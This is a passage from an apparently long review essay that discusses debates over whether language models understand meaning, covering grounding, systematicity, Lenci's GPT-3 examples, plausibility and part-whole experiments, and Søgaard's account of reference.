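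Lenci's *Understanding Natural Language Understanding Systems* (2023) gives two other replies. The first is that vectors from text are ungrounded but can be grounded. Older AI systems represented the concept of a dog with a symbol such as DOG, and nobody knew how to connect a discrete symbol to continuous visual information about actual dogs. Distributional models represent everything with continuous vectors, so they can combine words and images in one space. CLIP, which matches pictures with captions, and DALL·E 2, which makes pictures from descriptions, already did this. Lenci therefore regards the grounding objection as a good reason to add other kinds of data, not as a "killing argument". He claims only that such models are grounded in the sense that they combine different kinds of signal. A critic could answer that a photograph of a bear is another representation, and that the model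 still has no contact with actual bears.

Lenci's second reply is that reference is only part of meaning. The philosopher Diego Marconi distinguished referential competence, the ability to relate words to the world, from inferential competence, the knowledge of how words relate to one another. Someone may know that an aardvark is a nocturnal African mammal but be unable to pick one out, while someone else may correctly identify a kangaroo without knowing that it is a marsupial or comes from Australia. Lenci also points to research suggesting that people blind from birth can learn what things look like from how others talk about them. A model that reads only text could therefore have some knowledge of meaning, like the person who knows facts about aardvarks but can't recognize one.

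Text leaves things out because speakers tend not to mention what their listeners already know. Because of this tendency, called reporting bias, a corpus contains less information about the colour of strawberries than one would expect. Lenci cites a study in which models captured little about the typical shapes and other visual attributes of objects, with little or no improvement in bigger models. He thinks images could fix this, and his main criticism of language models is a different one.

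### The systematicity objection

In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks could not explain why anyone who understands "The black cat chases the brown dog" also understands "The black dog chases the brown cat". The two sentences share a structure, and each word contributes the same meaning to both. A system that applies rules to variables can handle both sentences because a rule such as "X chases Y" accepts any suitable X and Y. A network that turns each sentence into a vector may partly represent both sentences but not the connection between them.

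Iris Berent and Gary Marcus updated the argument in 2019. They hold that people make "across-the-board" generalisations, which apply to every member of a category however little it resembles earlier examples, while networks generalise only to items similar to those they trained on. Experiments with small artificial languages supported this view, because the networks handled many new combinations but did not follow the underlying rule consistently.

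Lenci replies that natural language is only partly systematic. A word's sense varies somewhat with the words it combines with. "Red", for instance, names different colours in "red hair" and "red wine". Many grammatical patterns extend to some new words and not to others, and speakers seem to extend them by analogy with cases they have heard. Contextual vectors suit this side of language better than fixed symbols do. The book's index places the same topics, systematicity, across-the-board and analogical generalisation, and partial productivity, in the closing discussion of chapter 9.

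The reply works against the claim that language is rule-governed throughout, but it does not explain the part that is regular, since the cat and dog sentences are related in the way Fodor and Pylyshyn described. Lenci accepts this, and later in the same article he writes that several aspects of human intelligence depend on fully abstract schemas of the kind Berent and Marcus defend, and that language models handle them poorly.

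### Where the two authors part

Sahlgren and Carlsson think the debate rests on the singleton fallacy, the assumption that a word like "understanding" names a single uniform phenomenon. They distinguish three kinds of understanding: structural, which lets someone produce coherent language; referential, which lets someone identify the things spoken of; and social, which lets someone interpret other people's intentions. Proficient speakers can be very bad at some of these in a particular setting, such as a specialist shop whose vocabulary they don't know. It is therefore better to ask how, and to what extent, a model understands.

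Lenci and Sahlgren use a chatbot to argue against treating the recovery of intents as the essence of understanding. A scripted program that books restaurant tables has a goal and sorts customers' replies into a short list of intents. On that view, the program would understand language more fully than a language model with near-human scores in reading comprehension. They consider the comparison absurd because the two systems do different jobs and can't be measured on a common scale.

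Lenci and Sahlgren think that text-only models have only structural understanding, but they see no theoretical reason why that should not count as understanding. They also draw on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who holds that people attribute beliefs and wishes to a system when that is the most convenient way to predict what it will do. People do this even with a chainsaw that "doesn't want to start". On this view, users will say a language system understands once it is complex enough, and asking whether it "truly" does is redundant if the answer makes no difference to its behaviour. Lenci and Sahlgren answer Bender and Koller's question about the hill with "a resounding yes".

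Lenci was much more sceptical two years later. He calls the models "linguistic illusionists" and predicts that bigger ones will improve the illusion without changing what they are. He also takes back most of the inferential competence he had seemed to grant them in his reply on grounding. Following Kyle Mahowald and colleagues, he divides the reasoning that language use requires into four areas: formal reasoning, knowledge of the world, keeping track of a situation as a story unfolds, and reasoning about other minds. Models of the time were far from human performance in all four. He attributes this to their vectors being organised by association and similarity, while inference needs structured "theories" of how things in the world and other people's minds work. Adding pictures would not help, because the models would just learn more associations.

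Lenci and Sahlgren agree on much. Both regard language models as distributional models, deny that the grounding objection is decisive, welcome the use of images and other data, and expect future systems to combine several techniques. Lenci concedes that people often understand sentences by shallow cues, and so behave like the "stochastic parrots" to which Bender and her co-authors compared language models in 2021. His notion of inferential competence also overlaps with what Sahlgren and Carlsson call structural understanding.

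Lenci disagrees with Sahlgren and Carlsson about whether it matters how a system produces its behaviour. Sahlgren and Carlsson hold that a difference that never shows in what a system does is of no practical interest. Lenci thinks two systems can give the same answer while only one understands, because only that one reached it through a theory of the subject. But he infers that models lack such theories from the mistakes they make, which are a difference in behaviour. If the mistakes disappeared, he would need other evidence that the theories are missing, while Sahlgren and Carlsson would have no further question to answer.

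### Lenci's evidence from GPT-3

Lenci's best-known examples come from GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. He told it that a 60-year-old tree had been 180 cm tall the year before and had since grown 20 cm. It correctly gave the height as 200 cm. He then told it the same about his friend John, also 60, and it again answered 200 cm. A person would object that 60-year-old men don't grow taller. Lenci concludes that GPT-3 either had no theory of how trees and people grow or did not use it.

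In another conversation, GPT-3 produced accurate accounts of Cicero and of tobacco, including tobacco's arrival in Europe in 1492. When Lenci asked what Cicero smoked, its answer was that he did not smoke but had written extensively on tobacco and considered it dangerous and unhealthy. GPT-3's earlier answers contained all the facts needed to rule this out.

The Cicero example is the better of the two, because a pupil who met the question about John in an arithmetic test might well accept the stated growth and write 200 cm. Both examples are single conversations, however, and GPT-3 could answer differently each time. Lenci notes that it sometimes answered the Cicero question correctly, but he treats those answers as accidents because most of the others resembled the bad one. The proportion of correct answers would have been more informative, since a model that uses its knowledge unreliably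 is different from one that has none.

Kauf and colleagues went beyond such anecdotes and tested, on 1,215 sentence pairs, whether models trained only to predict words give a higher probability to a plausible sentence than to a nearly identical implausible one. In the main set, they made the implausible version by swapping the participants, so both sentences contain the same words and a model cannot tell them apart just by which words occur together. Some of the swapped sentences describe impossible events ("The laptop bought the teacher"), and others describe events that are only unlikely ("The boy tutored the nanny").

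For models such as GPT-2, a sentence's score was the logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. A model got a pair right if the plausible sentence scored higher. For comparison, the researchers averaged plausibility ratings from 658 people.

| | Possible v. impossible | Likely v. unlikely |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100% | 95% |
| MPT | 97% | 84% |
| RoBERTa | 98% | 78% |
| BERT | 95% | 77% |
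| GPT-J | 93% | 75% |
| GPT-2 | 95% | 74% |
| Structured Distributional Model | 90% | about chance |
| PPMI of verb with subject and object | 66% | about chance |

The human score is perfect partly because the researchers excluded participants who did not rate the possible events clearly above the impossible ones. The second column is more informative. People also found those pairs less clear-cut, and their ratings differed by an average of 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.78 for the impossible events, but they still did much better than any model. The correlation between the models' scores and human ratings fell from 0.59 for the first kind of pair to 0.17 for the second.

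The study partly supports Lenci. The models performed well when a sentence changed from active to passive, but less well when synonyms replaced its words, so their knowledge of events depended to some extent on wording. But plausibility was one of the dimensions that organised the models' internal vectors, which is more structure than "association and similarity" suggests. Scores on the unlikely events also rose steadily with model size, although a gap remained at MPT's 30 billion parameters.

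Lenci expects progress from joining neural models to structured knowledge. One row of the table gives results for a small-scale version of this, the Structured Distributional Model, which he helped to develop and which looks up typical participants in an explicit graph of events. It did well on impossible events but no better than chance on unlikely ones, where all five large language models beat chance. The large models were trained on far more text, so this result doesn't settle whether structure helps, but it does show that they could beat chance on unlikely events without such a graph.

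### Newer models

Language models have improved greatly since then. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that they resolve many conversational implicatures, which are what a speaker suggests without stating. If someone praises a colleague only for punctuality, for example, a model can infer that the speaker may not think highly of the colleague. This is related to reasoning about other minds, one of Lenci's four areas. According to the same work, researchers are still deeply divided over whether a model that draws such inferences understands what it reads.

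Formal reasoning, another of the four, has changed most. By late 2026, language models had found proofs of major open problems in mathematics, written in languages that let a computer check every step. Text that only sounds right would fail that check, and a new theorem is not in the training data, so the models' reasoning here is not an illusion.

This counts against some of Lenci's claims more than others. He analyzed only what a model acquires by predicting words, not what it gains from later training. Newer models also train by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, so their proofs do not show what word prediction achieves alone. He also thought that the missing skills would probably require combining models with symbolic systems. A proof checker is a symbolic system, but it only accepts or rejects proofs, and the model has to find them. The proofs count most against his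 prediction that larger models would just be better illusionists. If the Cicero answer was evidence that GPT-3 had no structured knowledge of history, then a long correct proof is evidence that a model has some structured knowledge of mathematics. A model with a good theory of numbers could still have a poor theory of everyday subjects such as nannies.

New scores on Lenci's questions are weak evidence, because the questions have been public since 2023 and a model may have trained on them. *Semantic Abstraction for Natural Language Inference* (2026) warns that such contamination creates a "mirage of competence". It also interprets models' rigidity as a sign that they relate meanings in a fundamentally different way from people. *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a growing body of work in which fluent models struggle with meaning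 and seem to lack stable concepts. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) argues the opposite, using evidence from tasks that resemble invented languages. These tasks are a sensible choice because familiar word combinations help little with them.

In *The quasi-semantic competence of LLMs*, Proietti and Lenci (2025) looked directly for internal structure by testing the relation between part and whole. This relation runs in one direction, so if a wheel is part of a car, a car is not part of a wheel. They counted a model as knowing the relation only if it also rejected the reverse. GPT-4 did best, but reached at most 69% on the harder of their two datasets. The smaller Llama-2-7b-chat could list many parts of an object but fell below chance when judging statements about those same parts. When the researchers compared sentence probabilities instead of asking questions, the Llama models did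 better, with an error rate of about 25%.

They then examined Llama's vectors. If the model has a general concept of being a part, the step from a whole to its part should point in roughly the same direction for every pair. They estimated that direction by averaging over n known pairs, and scored each pair by how well its own step agreed with the average:

direction = (1/n) × Σ (partᵢ − wholeᵢ)

score of pair i = direction · (partᵢ − wholeᵢ)

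The researchers left each pair out of the average when scoring it. Random pairs of words scored about zero. More than a quarter of the genuine pairs scored below zero, and only 10% to 14% scored above the best random pair. But when the researchers computed separate directions for vehicles, mammals, buildings and birds, pairs averaged between 32 and 44 on the direction for their own class and between −2 and 9 on the others. Llama-2 seems to have encoded something like "part of a vehicle" and "part of a bird" without a general "part of". Proietti and Lenci call this a "quasi-semantic" competence.

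This is the most relevant evidence for Lenci's view, because it concerns how knowledge is organised and not just whether answers are right. But Llama-2 and GPT-4 date from 2023, and GPT-4's lead over Llama suggests that newer models would do better, at least on the questions. The vector test also covers only the layers where words enter and leave the network. A Transformer does most of its computation between those layers, and could compute a general relation there that has no single direction in the input or output layer. Proietti and Lenci note that researchers dispute whether concepts correspond to directions at all.

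By 2024, Lenci had become more cautious about what happens inside the models. In a talk in Naples, *Perché l'Intelligenza Artificiale crede di fare a meno della teoria linguistica* ("Why artificial intelligence believes it can do without linguistic theory", 2024), he repeated that they are rich in facts and "factoids" but lack many of the skills needed to reason and communicate. Yet he also said that nobody knows what information their internal representations encode, or how their internal states cause their behaviour. This is hard to reconcile with his confident diagnosis of 2023, which was about those same representations. He recommended research that traces behaviour to specific components of a network, and he quoted with interest a suggestion by Melanie Mitchell and David Krakauer that AI has created machines with "new modes of understanding". Their suggestion is close to what Sahlgren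 and Carlsson had argued in 2021.

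## How have reviewers and later researchers responded?

Cambridge University Press lists two journal reviews of Lenci and Sahlgren's book, by James Pustejovsky in *WORD* and Paloma Sánchez Hernández in the *International Journal of Ibero-American Linguistics*. It quotes an entirely favourable extract from each. Publishers pick extracts to sell books, and the *WORD* extract has two cuts, so the extracts are poor evidence of what the reviewers found missing.

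Pustejovsky, a linguist at Brandeis University, praises the book's account of the field's historical and theoretical foundations and calls it a bridge between theories of meaning and practical language processing. He also thinks the book matters to formal semantics, which uses logic to describe meaning, because researchers there increasingly use distributional methods and the distribution of words can help linguists understand the formal properties of meaning. His approval carries some weight because he developed a quite different theory, the generative lexicon, in which the entry for a word has internal structure. The entry for "novel", for instance, includes what novels are for, which is how a hearer knows that someone who "began a novel" began reading or writing it. However, Pustejovsky also wrote the endorsement printed in the book, where he calls it a "landmark contribution" and expects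 it to become the standard work for reference and teaching, so his review is not a second, independent opinion.

Sánchez Hernández values the book for relating distributional semantics to other theories of meaning, so that readers can compare them. The reviewer also sees the growing relevance of AI as confirming "the natural progress of semantic theories". That seems too generous, since a successful application shows that word vectors are useful but not which theory of meaning is right.

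### Citations and teaching

In February 2026 the publisher's page listed 31 publications that cite the book. Lenci or Sahlgren wrote or co-wrote at least four of them. Others are about Ancient Greek, short-term memory, English–Chinese translation and the regulation of medical devices, which suggests that many readers use the book as a general reference on vector methods. Cognitive scientists have also cited it on how learning from word co-occurrence fits into a full theory of meaning and cognition. Nobody yet knows the answer, though the success of distributional models suggests that people learn a good deal about meaning this way.

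One of the four is Sahlgren's 2024 article *Distributional Legacy*, which appeared in *WORD*, the journal that had published Harris's *Distributional Structure* 70 years earlier. Its subtitle, "The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Harris's Distributional Program", adapts the physicist Eugene Wigner's 1960 phrase about the usefulness of mathematics in science. The subtitle gives Harris more credit than the book's first chapter, where Lenci and Sahlgren say that he offered no distributional semantics. Crediting his programme is also difficult historically, because Brunila and LaViolette found that the early papers on vector models mostly didn't cite him. The models' success is therefore better evidence for the method than for his influence.

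Pustejovsky has also used the book in teaching. Pustejovsky and Jezek (2026), in *Distributed Compositionality*, include it in the references for a half-day tutorial at LREC, a conference on language resources, held in Palma in May 2026. The tutorial's subtitle is "Formal Foundations for Distributional Semantics", and many of the works on the list are about how the meanings of words combine. In a 2010 paper by Marco Baroni and Roberto Zamparelli, for example, nouns are vectors and adjectives are matrices:

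vector of "red wine" = RED × wine

Adding a fixed vector for "red" would move every noun by the same amount. Multiplying by a matrix can change "wine" in one way and "hair" in another. Paul Smolensky's 1990 method deals with who does what to whom. It multiplies every entry of a word's vector by every entry of a vector for the word's role, then adds up the results:

"the cat chases the dog" = cat ⊗ chaser + dog ⊗ chased

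Swapping the animals changes the result, whereas a plain sum of the word vectors would stay the same. This addresses part of Fodor and Pylyshyn's complaint about systematicity, because the two sentences use the same parts in a regular way. The choice of readings suggests that Pustejovsky, despite his praise, thinks distributional semantics still needs a formal theory of composition.

### Are meanings that depend on other words too unstable?

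Grindrod, Porter and Hansen (2024), in *Distributional Semantics, Holism, and the Instability of Meaning*, examine an older philosophical worry about meaning holism, the view that a word's meaning is determined by its relations to other words. Distributional models are holistic in this sense because a vector records a word's relations to the rest of the vocabulary. The paper cites earlier work by Lenci and, like Sahlgren, uses Saussure's example of "mouton" and "sheep".

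The invented counts used earlier to explain count models show what this involves. "Dog" occurred 8 times with "feed" and 2 times with "drive", and "cat" 9 times and once. Suppose the corpus gains eight sentences about driving cats to the vet. The total rises from 40 to 48, and the PMI of "dog" with "feed" changes from 0.83 to

log₂(8 × 48 / (10 × 18)) ≈ 1.09

None of the new sentences mentions a dog, but the vector for "dog" has changed.

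According to the instability objection, this leaves communication unexplained. No two people know exactly the same words or have heard them in the same sentences. If every such difference changes the meanings of other words, two people may never mean the same thing by any word, yet they usually understand each other. In the most extreme version, which Peter Pagin calls the "total change thesis", any change in a language changes all of it.

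Grindrod and colleagues reply by distinguishing two kinds of instability. Absolute instability is a change in where the words lie in the space, and differential instability is a change in their distances relative to one another. For example, rotating the whole space by 90 degrees moves "dog" from (8, 2) to (−2, 8) and "cat" from (9, 1) to (−1, 9). Every coordinate changes, but the cosine between the two words is still 0.99. Grindrod and colleagues argue that only differential instability matters for communication. On this view, much of the apparent disagreement is unimportant, because two runs of the same neural method can give a word quite different coordinates but much the same neighbours.

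They then built two small language models and tracked both kinds of instability as the training corpora grew. A word's resistance to change was roughly proportional to how frequently and consistently people used it. Arithmetic shows why frequency should help. If "cat" had occurred ten times, the eight new sentences would reduce its cosine with "dog" from 0.99 to 0.86. If it had occurred ten thousand times in the same proportions, the cosine would stay at 0.99. Grindrod and colleagues regard the remaining instability as useful because it lets meanings shift when usage does.

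The weak point of the defence is the standard for successful communication. If a speaker and a hearer must have exactly the same meaning in mind, even a small difference in relative distance would make communication fail. The defence therefore works only if similar meanings are enough. That is plausible in everyday talk, where people manage with slightly different ideas of "soup" or "fairness", but the defence still needs an account of how similar the meanings must be. The experiments can't settle this, because they measure how far the models change, not how much change would make a conversation fail.

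The 2022 comparison by Lenci, Sahlgren and their colleagues makes the problem look larger, because static models trained on the same text arranged most words very differently. The stability of a distributional meaning therefore depends on the method used to compute it, and nobody knows which method, if any, resembles what people do. Because the models used different methods, the comparison doesn't show what happens when one method is trained on more text.

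Someone who accepts only the weak version of the Distributional Hypothesis can avoid the objection. On that version, contexts are only evidence of meaning, so a change in a vector is a change in the evidence, and the meaning may stay the same. Grindrod and colleagues mention this possibility, citing Lenci, and set it aside. The objection is most serious for Saussure's notion of value, which Lenci and Sahlgren draw on.

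### Do language models refer to things?

Anders Søgaard, of the University of Copenhagen, also gives relative distances a central role in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, a paper he presented at the 2025 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. Søgaard (2025) does not cite the book, but like Lenci he starts from Marconi's distinction between inferential and referential competence. He sorts the debate into five positions and defends a sixth.

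| Position | Do models grasp relations between words? | Do their words refer to things? |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax only | No | No |
| Inference only | Yes | No |
| Reference through structure | Yes | Yes, because their internal structure resembles that of the world |
| Reference through communication | Yes | Yes, because they learn words from people who refer to things |
| Reference for chatbots only | Yes | Only if people have given them feedback in conversation |
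| Søgaard's combination | Yes | Yes, through both structure and communication |

Søgaard quickly dismisses the "syntax only" position, which he attributes to Searle and to Bender and Koller. A model that could memorise all its training data would need no grasp of meaning to supply "viewest" in Shakespeare's "Look in thy mirror and tell the face thou ____". But models are too small for that, so they have to guess, and guessing well requires knowing, for example, that whoever buys a car buys a vehicle. Søgaard calls a broad, interpretable network of such relations a "world model". He suspects that most people who say models have no semantics really mean that models have no reference.

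His standard for a world model is low, since he allows that a database such as WordNet, an electronic dictionary of relations between words, can be one, though few people would say that WordNet understands English. He also sets aside how reliable a model's inferences are, because a misleading association can be as semantic as a sound one. Lenci's doubts in 2023 were largely about reliability, so the two can agree about what models do and still disagree about whether they have inferential competence.

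The argument for reference through structure comes from translation. A program can learn one set of vectors from English text and another from German text, then look for a single linear map W that lines them up:

W × vector("dog") ≈ vector("Hund")

If words have similar relative positions in both languages, a few dozen known pairs, such as numerals or loan words, are enough to find W, which can then be used to translate other words. In later methods, which needed no known pairs, one network learned to map English vectors into the German space and a second learned to tell the results from real German vectors, until the second could no longer do so. Søgaard argues that this would be impossible if models had learned only syntax or relations between words, so they must have learned more.

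This doesn't follow, because the German vectors also come from text. Speakers of both languages talk about dogs, bread and weather, so the relations between words would be similar in both even if neither model could refer to anything. Søgaard has better evidence from images. He and his colleagues found that the vectors of language models can be lined up with those of vision models with very little help, although the two kinds of model learn different tasks from different data. Søgaard calls this kind of link "weak" reference because it connects words to a representation of the world, whereas "strong" reference would connect them to the world itself. He claims evidence only for the weak kind, so someone who denies that models refer to actual dogs could accept all his findings.

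Basing reference on structure also faces a general objection, which the mathematician Max Newman raised in 1928. Given enough objects, one can always define relations among them that match a given structure, so the mere existence of a match is almost uninformative. Søgaard answers that the measure of distance is fixed in advance as the cosine, so a match could fail. He also adopts the philosopher Nicholas Shea's condition that the match must help explain why the system succeeds, and cites studies in which models performed better the more their structure resembled that of other models or of knowledge bases. The first answer is convincing, but the second is less so, because better training could improve both the structure and the performance without one explaining the other.

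Other philosophers base reference on communication. On Saul Kripke's account of names, a person can refer to Aristotle without knowing much about him, because a chain of speakers leads back to the people who first used the name. A language model learns the name from writers in that chain. Søgaard objects that this is too permissive, since a model that had learned only that capital letters often follow full stops would be in the same chain. He also points out that training starts from random numbers, which affect the finished model but have nothing to do with its links to speakers. A follower of Kripke could reply that Søgaard conflates reference with understanding, since a child can refer to Aristotle by repeating the name in a question without understanding much about him.

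Patrick Butlin, and separately Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière, argue that chatbots can refer because they learn from conversations with people. Søgaard imagines a language model already so good at dialogue that this extra training changes none of its parameters. On their view, the resulting chatbot would refer and the original model would not, although the two are identical, and the same would hold for all their copies. Søgaard finds this absurd and concludes that the position is inconsistent. But many philosophers already accept that internally identical speakers can refer to different things. In Hilary Putnam's thought experiment, two people are alike in every internal respect, but their word "water" refers to different liquids because they live on different planets. Anyone who agrees with Putnam can also accept that two identical models differ in reference because of their histories.

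Søgaard's own proposal combines structure and communication. Structure suits colour words, because the relations between colours can largely determine which word goes with which colour, while communication suits proper names. He admits that the reasons for preferring communication to structure are not strong, and that it is still unclear whether a model can learn the special role of words like "I" and "here" from word statistics. The proposal is sensible for colour words and proper names, but it is also the least risky of the six, since it holds if either route to reference works for some words.

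Giosuè Baggio and Elliot Murphy hold the opposing view that models have only inference, although they seem to accept that chains of communication explain reference for some kinds of words. One of their objections is about tokens, the units of text that a model processes. Tokens are often fragments of words, and a fragment of "Aristotle" has no history of people using it to refer to him. Søgaard reports this as a further difficulty for accounts based on communication, but it would also affect the part of his own proposal about names. He could answer that a model combines the fragments as it processes a sentence, and that the whole name has the required history.
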